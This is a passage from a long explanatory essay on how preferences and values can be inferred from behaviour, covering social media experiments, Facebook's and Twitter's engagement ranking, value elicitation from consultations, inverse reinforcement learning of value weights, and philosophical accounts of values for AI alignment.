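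A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid some to leave for six weeks and the rest to leave for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, compared with 0.27 for the average psychological treatment. The Instagram result missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance once they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

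People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps. In the model, W was the value of another feed, and it might have been higher if people had gone for a walk instead.

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports the newest results, from four experiments in which researchers told young adults to use social media for no more than 30 or 60 minutes a day. The experiments included over 870 people and found no improvement in mental health. But the vast majority of those with a limit went over it, so the results are better evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down than about the effect of cutting down. The two-selves model would predict this failure to stop, although some of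 them may never have wanted to use social media less.

An average effect of zero could also hide benefits for some people. A population-based study covered in Psychiatric News (*Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults*, 2026) suggests that heavy users with symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from cutting down. Most of the research so far comes from the United States and Western Europe, but Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues plan a worldwide experiment after pilots in three countries (*Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, 2025).

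### Staying because everyone else does

People who have no trouble controlling themselves can also spend hours on an app they would be better off without. Sunstein describes a study in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to leave TikTok or Instagram for a month. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But if everyone at their college left together, the students would on average pay $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram.

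A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there may be making a careful, sensible choice. Like Alex, who couldn't move to a new city without his friends, she can only choose for herself. Her return visits suggest that she values the app on reflection, and in a sense she does, but only because everyone else uses it. Almost two thirds of active TikTok users in the study seemed worse off because the app existed.

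### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. But the impulsive self also gets something out of each video, and the formula for net utility leaves that out. If we added 0.5 for every item she watches, the 19-item session would go from −4 to 5.5. It would still be worse than the 11-item session, which would go from 4 to 9.5, but better than staying away. We can't tell from the record of her sessions whether to add the 0.5. Deciding that takes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

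There are good reasons to favour what people want on reflection over what they want in the moment. When people reflect, they consider later effects, such as being tired the next morning. They also act on their reflective preferences, for example by buying small bags of Doritos or deleting an app, so the evidence for these preferences includes behaviour as well as what people say.

But reflective choices can be poor guides too. Morewedge and colleagues point out that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films, then stream lowbrow ones and often enjoy them. A nurse who adds a three-hour documentary to her list on Sunday may be thinking about the person she would like to be. On Thursday, after a night shift, she probably knows better what she needs. Sunstein notes that people don't regret all the time they waste, because some of it is rest. Kleinberg et al. accept that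 quick, automatic choices can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practised in a predictable setting. They define preferences as what people would choose with more deliberation, but admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

The nurse's opinion on Friday may be better evidence than either her list or what she watched, because by then she knows what the evening was like. Her opinion still isn't conclusive, because people who have slept well may forget how much they needed to do nothing.

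### Who decides which clicks to ignore

If some clicks don't reflect what people want, somebody has to decide which ones. A critic can object that this gives companies and governments an excuse for paternalism. They could give a person what they think her better self would want and dismiss anything she does, including complaining about it, as impulse.

Kleinberg et al. argue that people explore too little online, so their past choices understate how much they like variety. They say in a note that a recommender system would have to override users' apparent preferences to correct for this. That might help someone who is bored with the same five websites, but it could misjudge someone who reads only about cycling because he likes it.

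One reply is that ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because it favours the impulsive self. Any ranking will affect what people choose, just as where a host puts a bowl of food affects how much his guest eats. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies could avoid the issue by sticking to clicks, but it doesn't show that companies should decide what people really want.

A reasonable policy would be to discount someone's clicks only when she has asked for this, by setting a limit or answering a question, and to let her change her mind. A pantry that stopped ordering Doritos because its makers disapproved of them would be paternalistic, but one that went back to small bags because its owner had bought only small bags for years would be following her own rule, which she could change whenever she liked. This policy would do nothing for people who never set a limit, and it might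 not do much for those who do. Most people in the experiments Dolan reports went over their limits, although the researchers had chosen those limits for them.

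## Heated debate and anger

An angry reply takes more effort than a click, but it doesn't necessarily show more clearly what a person cares about. Suppose two neighbours exchange 40 comments about a planned wind farm in their village's Facebook group, and the last few are insults. They evidently care about something, but it may not be the wind farm. At least five explanations fit, and several could be true at once.

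| Explanation | What else would support it |
|---|---|
| The wind farm matters to them | They also go to dull planning meetings about it, or give money to a campaign |
| They enjoy arguing with each other | They argue just as fiercely about football, then go for a drink |
| They are defending a group | Each lets a bad argument pass when it comes from their own side |
| One of them provoked the other | The anger began with a personal remark and ends with an apology |
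| An audience rewards them | They are milder in private messages, and angrier after an angry comment gets many likes |

All five explanations predict a long, angry exchange, so its length and anger give an observer little help in telling which one is right. To find out, the observer has to see the neighbours in another setting or with other people.

Large studies have the same ambiguity. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress, which found that people shared posts about the opposing political side twice as often as posts about their own. They may have been defending their group, but attacking the other side also wins approval from friends. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied 532,197 comments on online petitions and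 found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. Signing an angry comment puts a person's reputation at risk, which suggests conviction. But only people who sign can get credit for their anger, so they may also be seeking approval from an audience.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook began to treat conversation as a sign of what people value. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the news feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful interactions", such as a friend asking for advice or a news article that people wanted to discuss. Facebook did not publish the weights, but journalists later found them in internal documents. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned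 5, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. If all 40 of the neighbours' comments counted as significant, their quarrel would have earned as many points as 1,200 likes, before multipliers.

Facebook had already been counting each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, explain that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so Facebook assumed the post had made a stronger impression. The ten-month-old babies made a similar inference about a circle that jumped higher to reach a triangle. But the circle was trying to get to the triangle, whereas someone who reacts angrily to a post may never want to see another like it. The extra effort is evidence that she feels strongly about the post, but it doesn't show whether she is for or against it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's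 chief executive, encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show dislike, although using it made Facebook show them more posts of the same kind.

Facebook staff had little more than a month to choose the first weights for meaningful interactions, according to an internal note that CNN Business reported. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a lot of research had led to the change and that the company had tested several versions.

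Facebook got some of the results it wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices more prominent, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

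The points also changed what people wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had pushed its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their attacks, but Hagey and Horwitz report similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. If the party was telling the truth, its angrier posts were better evidence of how Facebook's formula worked than of what the party or its voters valued.

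Facebook lowered the weight on the angry emoji in stages:

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Later research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. After Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions in its feed ranking to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

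Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the story of Facebook rewarding anger is misleading, because all five new emoji had the same extra weight. The click counts support this objection. In 2020 people clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would have added up to only about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion for love. Comments, at up to 30 points each, may well have promoted quarrels more than the emoji did.

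### An audit of Twitter

Facebook's documents don't show what individual users thought of the angry posts in their feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this question on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked what emotions the author of each tweet was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

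The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher for the tweets Twitter chose than for the most recent ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
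| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People may see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts. The comparison with recent tweets helps account for this, since both sets reflected people's choice of accounts. For political tweets, people's answers count against the idea that Twitter's ranking was finding the angry tweets they most wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent and stated preference conflicted, as the two-selves model would predict. The conflict was modest, though, and across all topics people slightly preferred Twitter's selection.

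Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on people's answers, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less abuse of the reader's own side. Abuse of the other side was about as common in both feeds. People seem to have objected more to insults aimed at their own side than to insults in general.

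Ranking by stated preference may show people more of what they already agree with. On Facebook, though, Agan and colleagues found that the posts people said they wanted to see favoured their own race less than the feed did. Political loyalty may be different because people endorse it when they stop to think. But the simulated feed had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, and may have included few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the shift towards the reader's own side.

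### Later tests

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 American election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed, which reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, was less toxic than the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

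The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to learn about people from their own posts, but the study lasted only eight weeks, and Bluesky's users lean left.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched their own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

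The researchers suspect that replies are part of the reason. Likes and reposts correlated with how well a post matched the person's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to disagree, and a system that counts a reply as approval will show them more posts they disagree with. This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so there may have been only about 65 replies.

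### Anger that earns likes, and anger that readers imagine

If an audience rewards anger, people may express more of it without caring more about the subject. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether such rewards increase expressed outrage, using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. A program identified tweets that expressed moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets, but they couldn't rule out every other cause.

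They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, people learned to choose it more often. Many didn't need to learn, since among those whose feed had been three-quarters outrage, the odds of choosing outrage on the first turn were about 5 to 1. But the researchers had told participants to work out what the network liked and had given them an incentive to collect likes. The experiments therefore show that people can adjust their anger to an audience, but not that they usually do.

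The effect on Twitter was small. If their likes doubled, someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day would post about a quarter of a tweet more. The effect could add up over years, or matter more for a politician whose likes increase a hundredfold, but much of the outrage could still come from conviction.

Observers may also misjudge how angry a writer is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged people within 15 minutes of their own political tweet and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and estimated those feelings. In three studies, readers' estimates of outrage were about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers' own reports. There was no such gap for happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage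 more. In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, Carriere (2026) found duplicated observations in the data for these studies, but the results held after he corrected the error.

Brady told Nordot that the study couldn't fully distinguish between writers exaggerating their anger and readers overestimating it. Writers might also have played down their anger when a university asked about it. Still, the readers' guesses tracked the writers' reports, so an angry tweet is evidence of an angry writer, but readers tend to overestimate how angry the writer is. A program trained on readers' labels to recognise anger would probably make the same mistake.

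### What the neighbours actually say

What people say in an argument can reveal more about their values than how heated it gets. If one neighbour writes that the turbines will spoil the lake and the other that the village needs the income, an observer learns something that counting their comments could not show. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, developed a way to use such reasons, extending a 2022 paper led by Siebert. They start from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. On this view, a value that influenced a considered choice should appear in the person's explanation of that choice.

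Liscio and colleagues used data from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that consulted 1,376 people about energy policy in 2020. Participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice in writing. Four annotators labelled the values in 3,229 explanations. The researchers then trained a language model to recognise the five most common values in new explanations. It scored 0.64, where 1 would mean no missed or wrong labels.

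To estimate values from choices alone, the method scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the options that value is relevant to. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 explanations of that option mentioned it. Suppose a resident gives 70 points to letting the market decide and 30 to building at a few large sites. She explains only the first choice, saying that local firms would work together, which the program labels as cooperation.

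| Value | Market decides (70) | A few large sites (30) | Score from choices | Score after her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Relevant | Relevant | 100 | 30 |
| Cooperation | Relevant | – | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | Relevant | – | 70 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | – | Relevant | 30 | 30 |
| Self-determination | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Her choices put cost-effectiveness first, but she mentions only cooperation when she explains why she chose the market. The method gives priority to her explanation, so it treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to her in that choice and removes those 70 points. Cooperation and leadership are then tied, and the method ranks cooperation higher because she mentioned it.

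Oddly, leadership now ranks above cost-effectiveness in this example, even though she mentioned neither. This happens because the method removes points only from values that scored higher than the one she mentioned.

To test the method, two people who knew the consultation read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both made. On those, the full method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone. The choices-only method was at a disadvantage because cost-effectiveness was relevant to every option, so that value came first or joint first for everybody. Using explanations alone worked almost as well as using explanations and choices together. Nobody asked the participants which value mattered more to them, so the test shows only that the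 program's interpretations of explanations somewhat match other people's, possibly including their mistakes.

When people's choices and reasons conflict, the researchers propose asking them about it. The program starts with the people whose two rankings differ most and checks whether it has interpreted their explanations correctly. If it has, the conflict is real, and the person can reconsider her choice or add a reason. In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as the answers, this worked no better than picking people at random. One problem was that the program tended to pick people who had written very little. A short explanation leaves most values tied, so the ranking based on it looks very different from a full ranking based on choices, even if the person is consistent.

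Interpreting the reasons people give in a quarrel takes more caution than interpreting those they give in a consultation. The neighbour who loves the lake may argue about subsidies because she thinks this will persuade her opponent. A reason she gives to friends, opponents and the council is better evidence of her values than one she gives only where it might persuade.

### "Not for any amount of money"

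Suppose she finally says that she wouldn't accept the wind farm for any amount of money. A model that weighs landscape against money would have to give landscape an enormous weight. A ranking of values can't represent her refusal, because it would look the same if she would accept €500. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may regard values as incomparable, which their complete rankings don't allow.

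She gives up no money by refusing an imaginary offer, so her refusal is weak evidence of how much she cares. One check is what she has given up for the landscape when nobody was watching. If she has spent her weekends clearing rubbish from the shore, the refusal probably reflects a strong value. If she wouldn't pay €200 for a hedge to hide her own ugly shed, the view probably isn't worth more to her than any sum of money.

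Another check is to offer a trade that doesn't involve money, such as accepting one turbine by the lake to prevent three in a nature reserve. Someone who wants as much unspoilt landscape as possible should say yes. If she says no, she may love this particular lake, or she may have a rule against helping to spoil any landscape. Either could be a sincere value, but neither is the same as giving more weight to landscape in general.

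A real offer in private would help test whether she was taking a stance. She may have refused in public to impress her neighbours, or because people who name a price early tend to get less. Accepting €20,000 in private would suggest a motive like these, unless she badly needed the money. Refusing it would show only that €20,000 wasn't enough.

She may also object to the offer itself. Sen's guest would decline tea from a host who also offered cocaine, and she may likewise see the cash payment as changing the situation, because accepting it would mean letting the developer buy her. If she would agree to the same turbines in return for a new village school, her refusal was more about being bought than about the lake.

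If a machine took her refusal to mean that avoiding a turbine has infinite weight, it would sacrifice the school to reduce the chance of a turbine by one in a million, which she almost certainly doesn't want. But if it dismissed the refusal as bargaining, it might make a sale she could never forgive. Until it knows more, it would do better to treat her refusal as a limit on what it may do on her behalf, and let her decide whether to lift it.

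## The value behind the act: means, ends and reasons

Many ordinary acts, like the neighbour's refusal to sell her view, could come from any of several values. An observer can predict these acts correctly for years and still be wrong about the value behind them.

Suppose a man goes to the gym almost every evening. He may go for his health, for his looks, or for the company of two friends who train at the same time. All three explanations predict that he will be there tomorrow at seven, and so does a program that has only counted his visits.

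Then the gym closes. If he went for his health, he will probably start running or swimming. If he went for his looks, he may buy weights to use at home. If he went for company, he will go wherever his friends go, even if they don't exercise there. In that last case, a program that had recorded his value as health would recommend a swimming pool when he wants to see his friends.

### Means and ends

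The philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Exercise and health are instrumental ends for him, because he wants them for what they lead to. Freedom from pain is a final end, because he wants it for itself.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, quotes this passage and proposes a formula that separates the two kinds of end. Slightly rearranged, it is

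V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

V(o) is the total value to a person of an outcome o, such as an evening at the gym. The term r(o) is the value he gets from o itself. The sum covers everything else, x, that o affects. For each x, the first bracket is how much better off he thinks he would be with x than without it, and the second is how much he thinks o raises the probability of x.

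The numbers below are invented. Each man cares about only one thing. The gym is worth 3 to each of them, staying at home is worth 0, and they choose by the softmax formula with a noise scale of 1.

| He goes for | How much it matters | How much going raises its chance | Evenings at the gym | After his friends leave | After he starts cycling to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 15 | 0.2 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
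| Looks | 6 | 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Company | 5 | 0.6 | 95% | 50% | 95% |

The cycling keeps him equally healthy whether or not he goes to the gym, so the gym no longer adds anything to his health.

The general test is to change what the act leads to and see what the person gives up. An observer can't easily change how much the man cares about his health, but can wait for a change in how much the gym contributes to it. The most useful changes force a choice. If his friends start meeting at the pub when he usually trains, he has to give up either their company or the gym.

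The test also works when he has several reasons. If he still goes to the gym on 82% of evenings after his friends leave, its worth to him has fallen from 3 to 1.5, so their company accounted for half of its original worth.

The formula uses the man's own probabilities, so the result depends on what he believes the gym does for him. If nobody tells him that his friends have left, he will turn up as usual the next evening. De Font-Reaulx raises a harder case, a person who smokes only because he thinks it has almost no effect on his health. The paper leaves open whether a machine should help him to smoke.

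The man may also keep going whatever the observer changes. That would suggest he enjoys lifting weights for its own sake, which is the r(o) in the formula, but it could also be habit. A month off with a broken wrist might help distinguish the two, since people probably lose a habit more easily than a pleasure.

### What a single number leaves out

A utility function that gives 3 to the gym and 0 to staying at home predicts that a man will go to the gym, but it doesn't include his reason for going. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can give high numbers both to being vaccinated and to not having the flu, but it can't represent that she wants the vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. An observer who concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding may offer her another dose, and won't think of offering her a mask, which could also help her avoid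 the flu.

De Font-Reaulx thinks this matters most for situations in which nobody has seen the person act. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or heard how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom tonight, because almost everyone wants to avoid being hurt. Music apps can predict what someone will like from the habits of similar listeners, but no such records exist for a new technology or a new kind of disaster. A machine could still work out what else people want from what they want for its own sake and what they think leads to it.

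This is a good objection to storing one number per outcome, but it is less damaging to inverse reinforcement learning, which already distinguishes an action's immediate reward from its total worth. A program whose list of features included having the flu could assign Miriam's reward to that feature and treat the vaccine as a means. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this. It is still difficult to work out from her behaviour where the reward belongs, as it was with the walker who might have loved the park or only the turn towards it. De Font-Reaulx's formula describes how values fit together once they are known, and he reports no experiment on recovering them.

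### Learning several values and their weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to recover agents' values from their behaviour in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of named values and give each its own reward function. A person's "value system" is then a set of weights, one for each value.

In one example, a driver chooses between a short route through the city and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is less efficient. An observer who inferred her main value from that one trip would probably get it wrong.

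The program first learns what each value means in practice from pairs of action sequences, each labelled with how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. It then holds those meanings fixed and uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on those values that best explain a particular agent's behaviour.

One test used simulated firefighters who gave different weights to professional practice and to saving lives at any cost. The program recovered these weights to within about 0.002, and more than 99% of the time it correctly predicted which of two action sequences the firefighters would prefer.

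The other test used simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, whose routes depended on the weights they gave to saving fuel, saving time and comfort. The program reproduced their routes exactly, apart from ties, but did not always recover the weights.

| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Inferred weights | Route comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
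| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The driver in the second row cares nothing about fuel, but the program gave fuel 15% of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can produce the same routes. In their results, the driver who ignores fuel and the driver who weights all three values equally had nearly the same average fuel cost (6.798 and 6.796) and the same average time cost (4.819), so no program could reliably tell these two drivers apart by their routes.

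Health and looks are similarly related at the gym, because much of the training that improves one also improves the other. Again, the remedy is to change what the act leads to. If both drivers had cars that burned more fuel on fast roads, they would probably take different routes.

These were favourable conditions. The simulated agents cared only about the listed values and combined them by addition, and the program had access to their complete policies rather than a sample of trips. Real drivers also choose routes for other reasons, such as needing petrol or avoiding the street where an ex-husband lives.

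Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated agents compare action sequences, both overall and by each value separately, and the program sorts the agents into groups that weight the values the same way. In a firefighting test with 15 agents and five different value systems, it usually found four groups and predicted 97% of the preferences left out of its training data.

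In a driving test, 28 agents had 14 different value systems. The program found only four to six groups but still predicted 91% of preferences. That may be good enough for choosing a bus route that most people like, but it would be a poor basis for telling one of the 28 what she cares about, because her group's weights may mostly reflect other people's values.

### How closely everyday acts track values

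Researchers know the values of simulated drivers because they set those values themselves, but to learn people's values they usually rely on questionnaires. Many researchers use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad life goals that apply across situations. The current version lists 19 values, including achievement, tradition and personal security, and arranges them in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict.

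Most researchers studying these values choose acts that ought to express them. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) instead used a ready-made list of 209 everyday acts, from washing dishes to going to a casino. The team asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each act in the past year, then measured their values about two weeks later.

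Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest, 0.37, was between valuing tradition and listening to religious programmes, and it accounts for only about 14% of the variation in how often people listened, after adjusting for age and gender. Buying books correlated with valuing freedom of thought at 0.32. Only four of the 19 values had a clear pattern of associated acts, and nine had no noticeable pattern.

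Correlations were stronger when the researchers added together the ten acts most closely related to each value, averaging 0.32 and reaching 0.45. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the acts and calculated the correlations using data from the same people.

Taking part in an exercise programme correlated only weakly with the 19 values. The strongest correlation was −0.16, with wanting to avoid upsetting other people, and the correlation with achievement was 0.04. If we knew only that the man goes to the gym, we would know almost nothing about which values matter most to him.

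Values may affect behaviour more than the weak correlations suggest. The list had few acts from work or school, where people mostly pursue achievement, and none about cooperating or quarrelling. Opposite motives can also cancel out. If half of a gym's members go for excitement and the other half for safety from illness, neither value will predict who goes, even though every member goes because of a value.

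Skimina and colleagues' second study could detect such mixtures. For a week, a phone app prompted 374 people seven times a day to report what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. The researchers analysed 9,416 acts that people said they had chosen freely. For each value, they picked out the acts for which people had rated it unusually important.

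Physical activity had 283 such links to values. Of these, 20% were to achievement, 18% to gaining an advantage for oneself, 15% to pleasure and 13% to avoiding danger. The researchers intended "gain some advantage for yourself" to measure a wish for wealth and control. But people also chose it for sleeping and eating, so they probably took it to mean anything that did them good, which for exercise could easily include health.

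Only three of the 17 most common kinds of activity were clearly linked to a single value. Watching television, for example, was linked to pleasure. For the other 14, as with going to the gym, an observer would need to know the person's reasons as well as the activity. These findings rely on self-reports, and someone who says she went running to be better than others may not know that she also went to get out of the house.

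### Values as ways of paying attention

Schwartz's values are very general, and Edelman thinks that general words such as "honesty" are too vague to guide anyone. He proposes that a value is a kind of policy about what to pay attention to. One person who values honesty with friends might watch for false impressions her friends could be getting and correct them, while another might notice what she feels about each subject and let it show.

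This changes what counts as a choice. When Edelman says something witty to colleagues, he has picked the best of several remarks, but those remarks occurred to him only because he was looking for witty ones. If he had been looking for kind ones, he would have had different options. Nobody can look for everything at once, so Edelman considers these decisions about attention among the biggest that people make, and an observer who hears only the final remark misses them.

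Not every policy of attention is a value, and Edelman separates them by how people justify them. One person chooses his words carefully because otherwise he will annoy his boss, and then he will lose his job. This is a chain, in which each reason depends on the next. If he gets a more relaxed boss, he can stop. Another person is honest with friends and finds that it does good in many unrelated ways. Edelman draws this as a star, and he says that such a policy has three properties:

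- its benefits are bountiful, so the person expects to discover more of them;
- they are redundant, so she would carry on if one of them turned out to be a mistake;
- they are untracked, so she doesn't check each time whether they have arrived.

He counts only policies of this second kind as values.

In a chain of reasons, a man might lift weights to have bigger arms, and want bigger arms to impress a colleague. If she gets engaged to someone else, he may cancel his gym membership. In a star, he might attend to how his body feels because he sleeps better, loses his temper less, can carry his daughter upstairs, and keeps noticing other benefits.

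Redundant reasons make the earlier test less reliable. Suppose the gym gives him health, company and calm, each worth 2, and he misses about one evening a year. If his friends leave, the total falls from 6 to 4 and he misses six or seven evenings a year, which an observer could easily attribute to colds. Each benefit seems unimportant when it alone disappears, but if all three disappeared, he would miss half his evenings. The observer therefore has to remove several benefits at once, which is hard to do with a real person.

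Edelman suggests two other ways to verify a value. One is to put the person in the relevant situation and see what she attends to or which options she comes up with. The other is to test whether she knows in detail when the policy makes sense. Someone who really practises honesty with friends should know when a frank opinion helps and when it is better to wait. The man at the gym should be able to say which pains mean he should stop.

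These tests are more demanding than asking people to pick words from a list, but they may detect skill instead of value. A confidence trickster knows when people expect honesty. A physiotherapist can tell which pains matter even if she does the job only for the money. Asking her why she learned to do this would help, but the test would then rely on her own account again.

The star also leaves out some things most people would call values. Edelman's essay describes Andrew, who is honest because he thinks honesty will save democracy. His reasoning is a chain, so Edelman classes it as a social vision rather than a value. But Andrew might go to prison for it, and a machine acting for him should presumably take it seriously. A woman who visits her mother's grave every Sunday may also be unable to name a single benefit of going.

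*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) develops the theory further, starting from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as the criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the wish for quiet reflects a value, because it concerns something she cherishes.

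The test is now whether the person considers paying attention to something part of living well, rather than whether it has many independent benefits. This test can include the grave example, but it also makes a value harder to detect from outside. Two people can look for the same quiet table, one because she considers intimacy part of a good life and the other because she wants to sell her friend insurance.

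Klingefjord and colleagues have a chatbot interview people about choices they have made and record the results on "values cards". Each card lists what a person attends to in a certain kind of situation. "Honesty" becomes several cards, including one about matching claims to the evidence and one about noticing how others could misread one's words. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. Participants are probably good judges of whether a card describes something they care about, but the figure doesn't show that they act on it.

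### Whether preferences are the wrong thing to infer

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preference is a thin concept, which ranks one option above another without describing either. Thick concepts, such as health, beauty and humour, describe something as well as praising it. People construct preferences from thick concepts and other reasons, often when they need to choose, so a machine that knows only the preferences will have trouble predicting new ones in a way that people would endorse.

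One response is to treat each thick concept as a feature and give it a weight, as Holgado-Sánchez's teams did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this but think it is not quite enough. Some concepts take a lot of inference to apply. No sensor could directly measure whether an act was helpful, for example; one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought her closer to it.

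They also argue that people can't always weigh their values against each other. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country where she would be comfortable but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 with either option would decide it, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to rank one option higher or rank them equally, so it can't represent her preferences.

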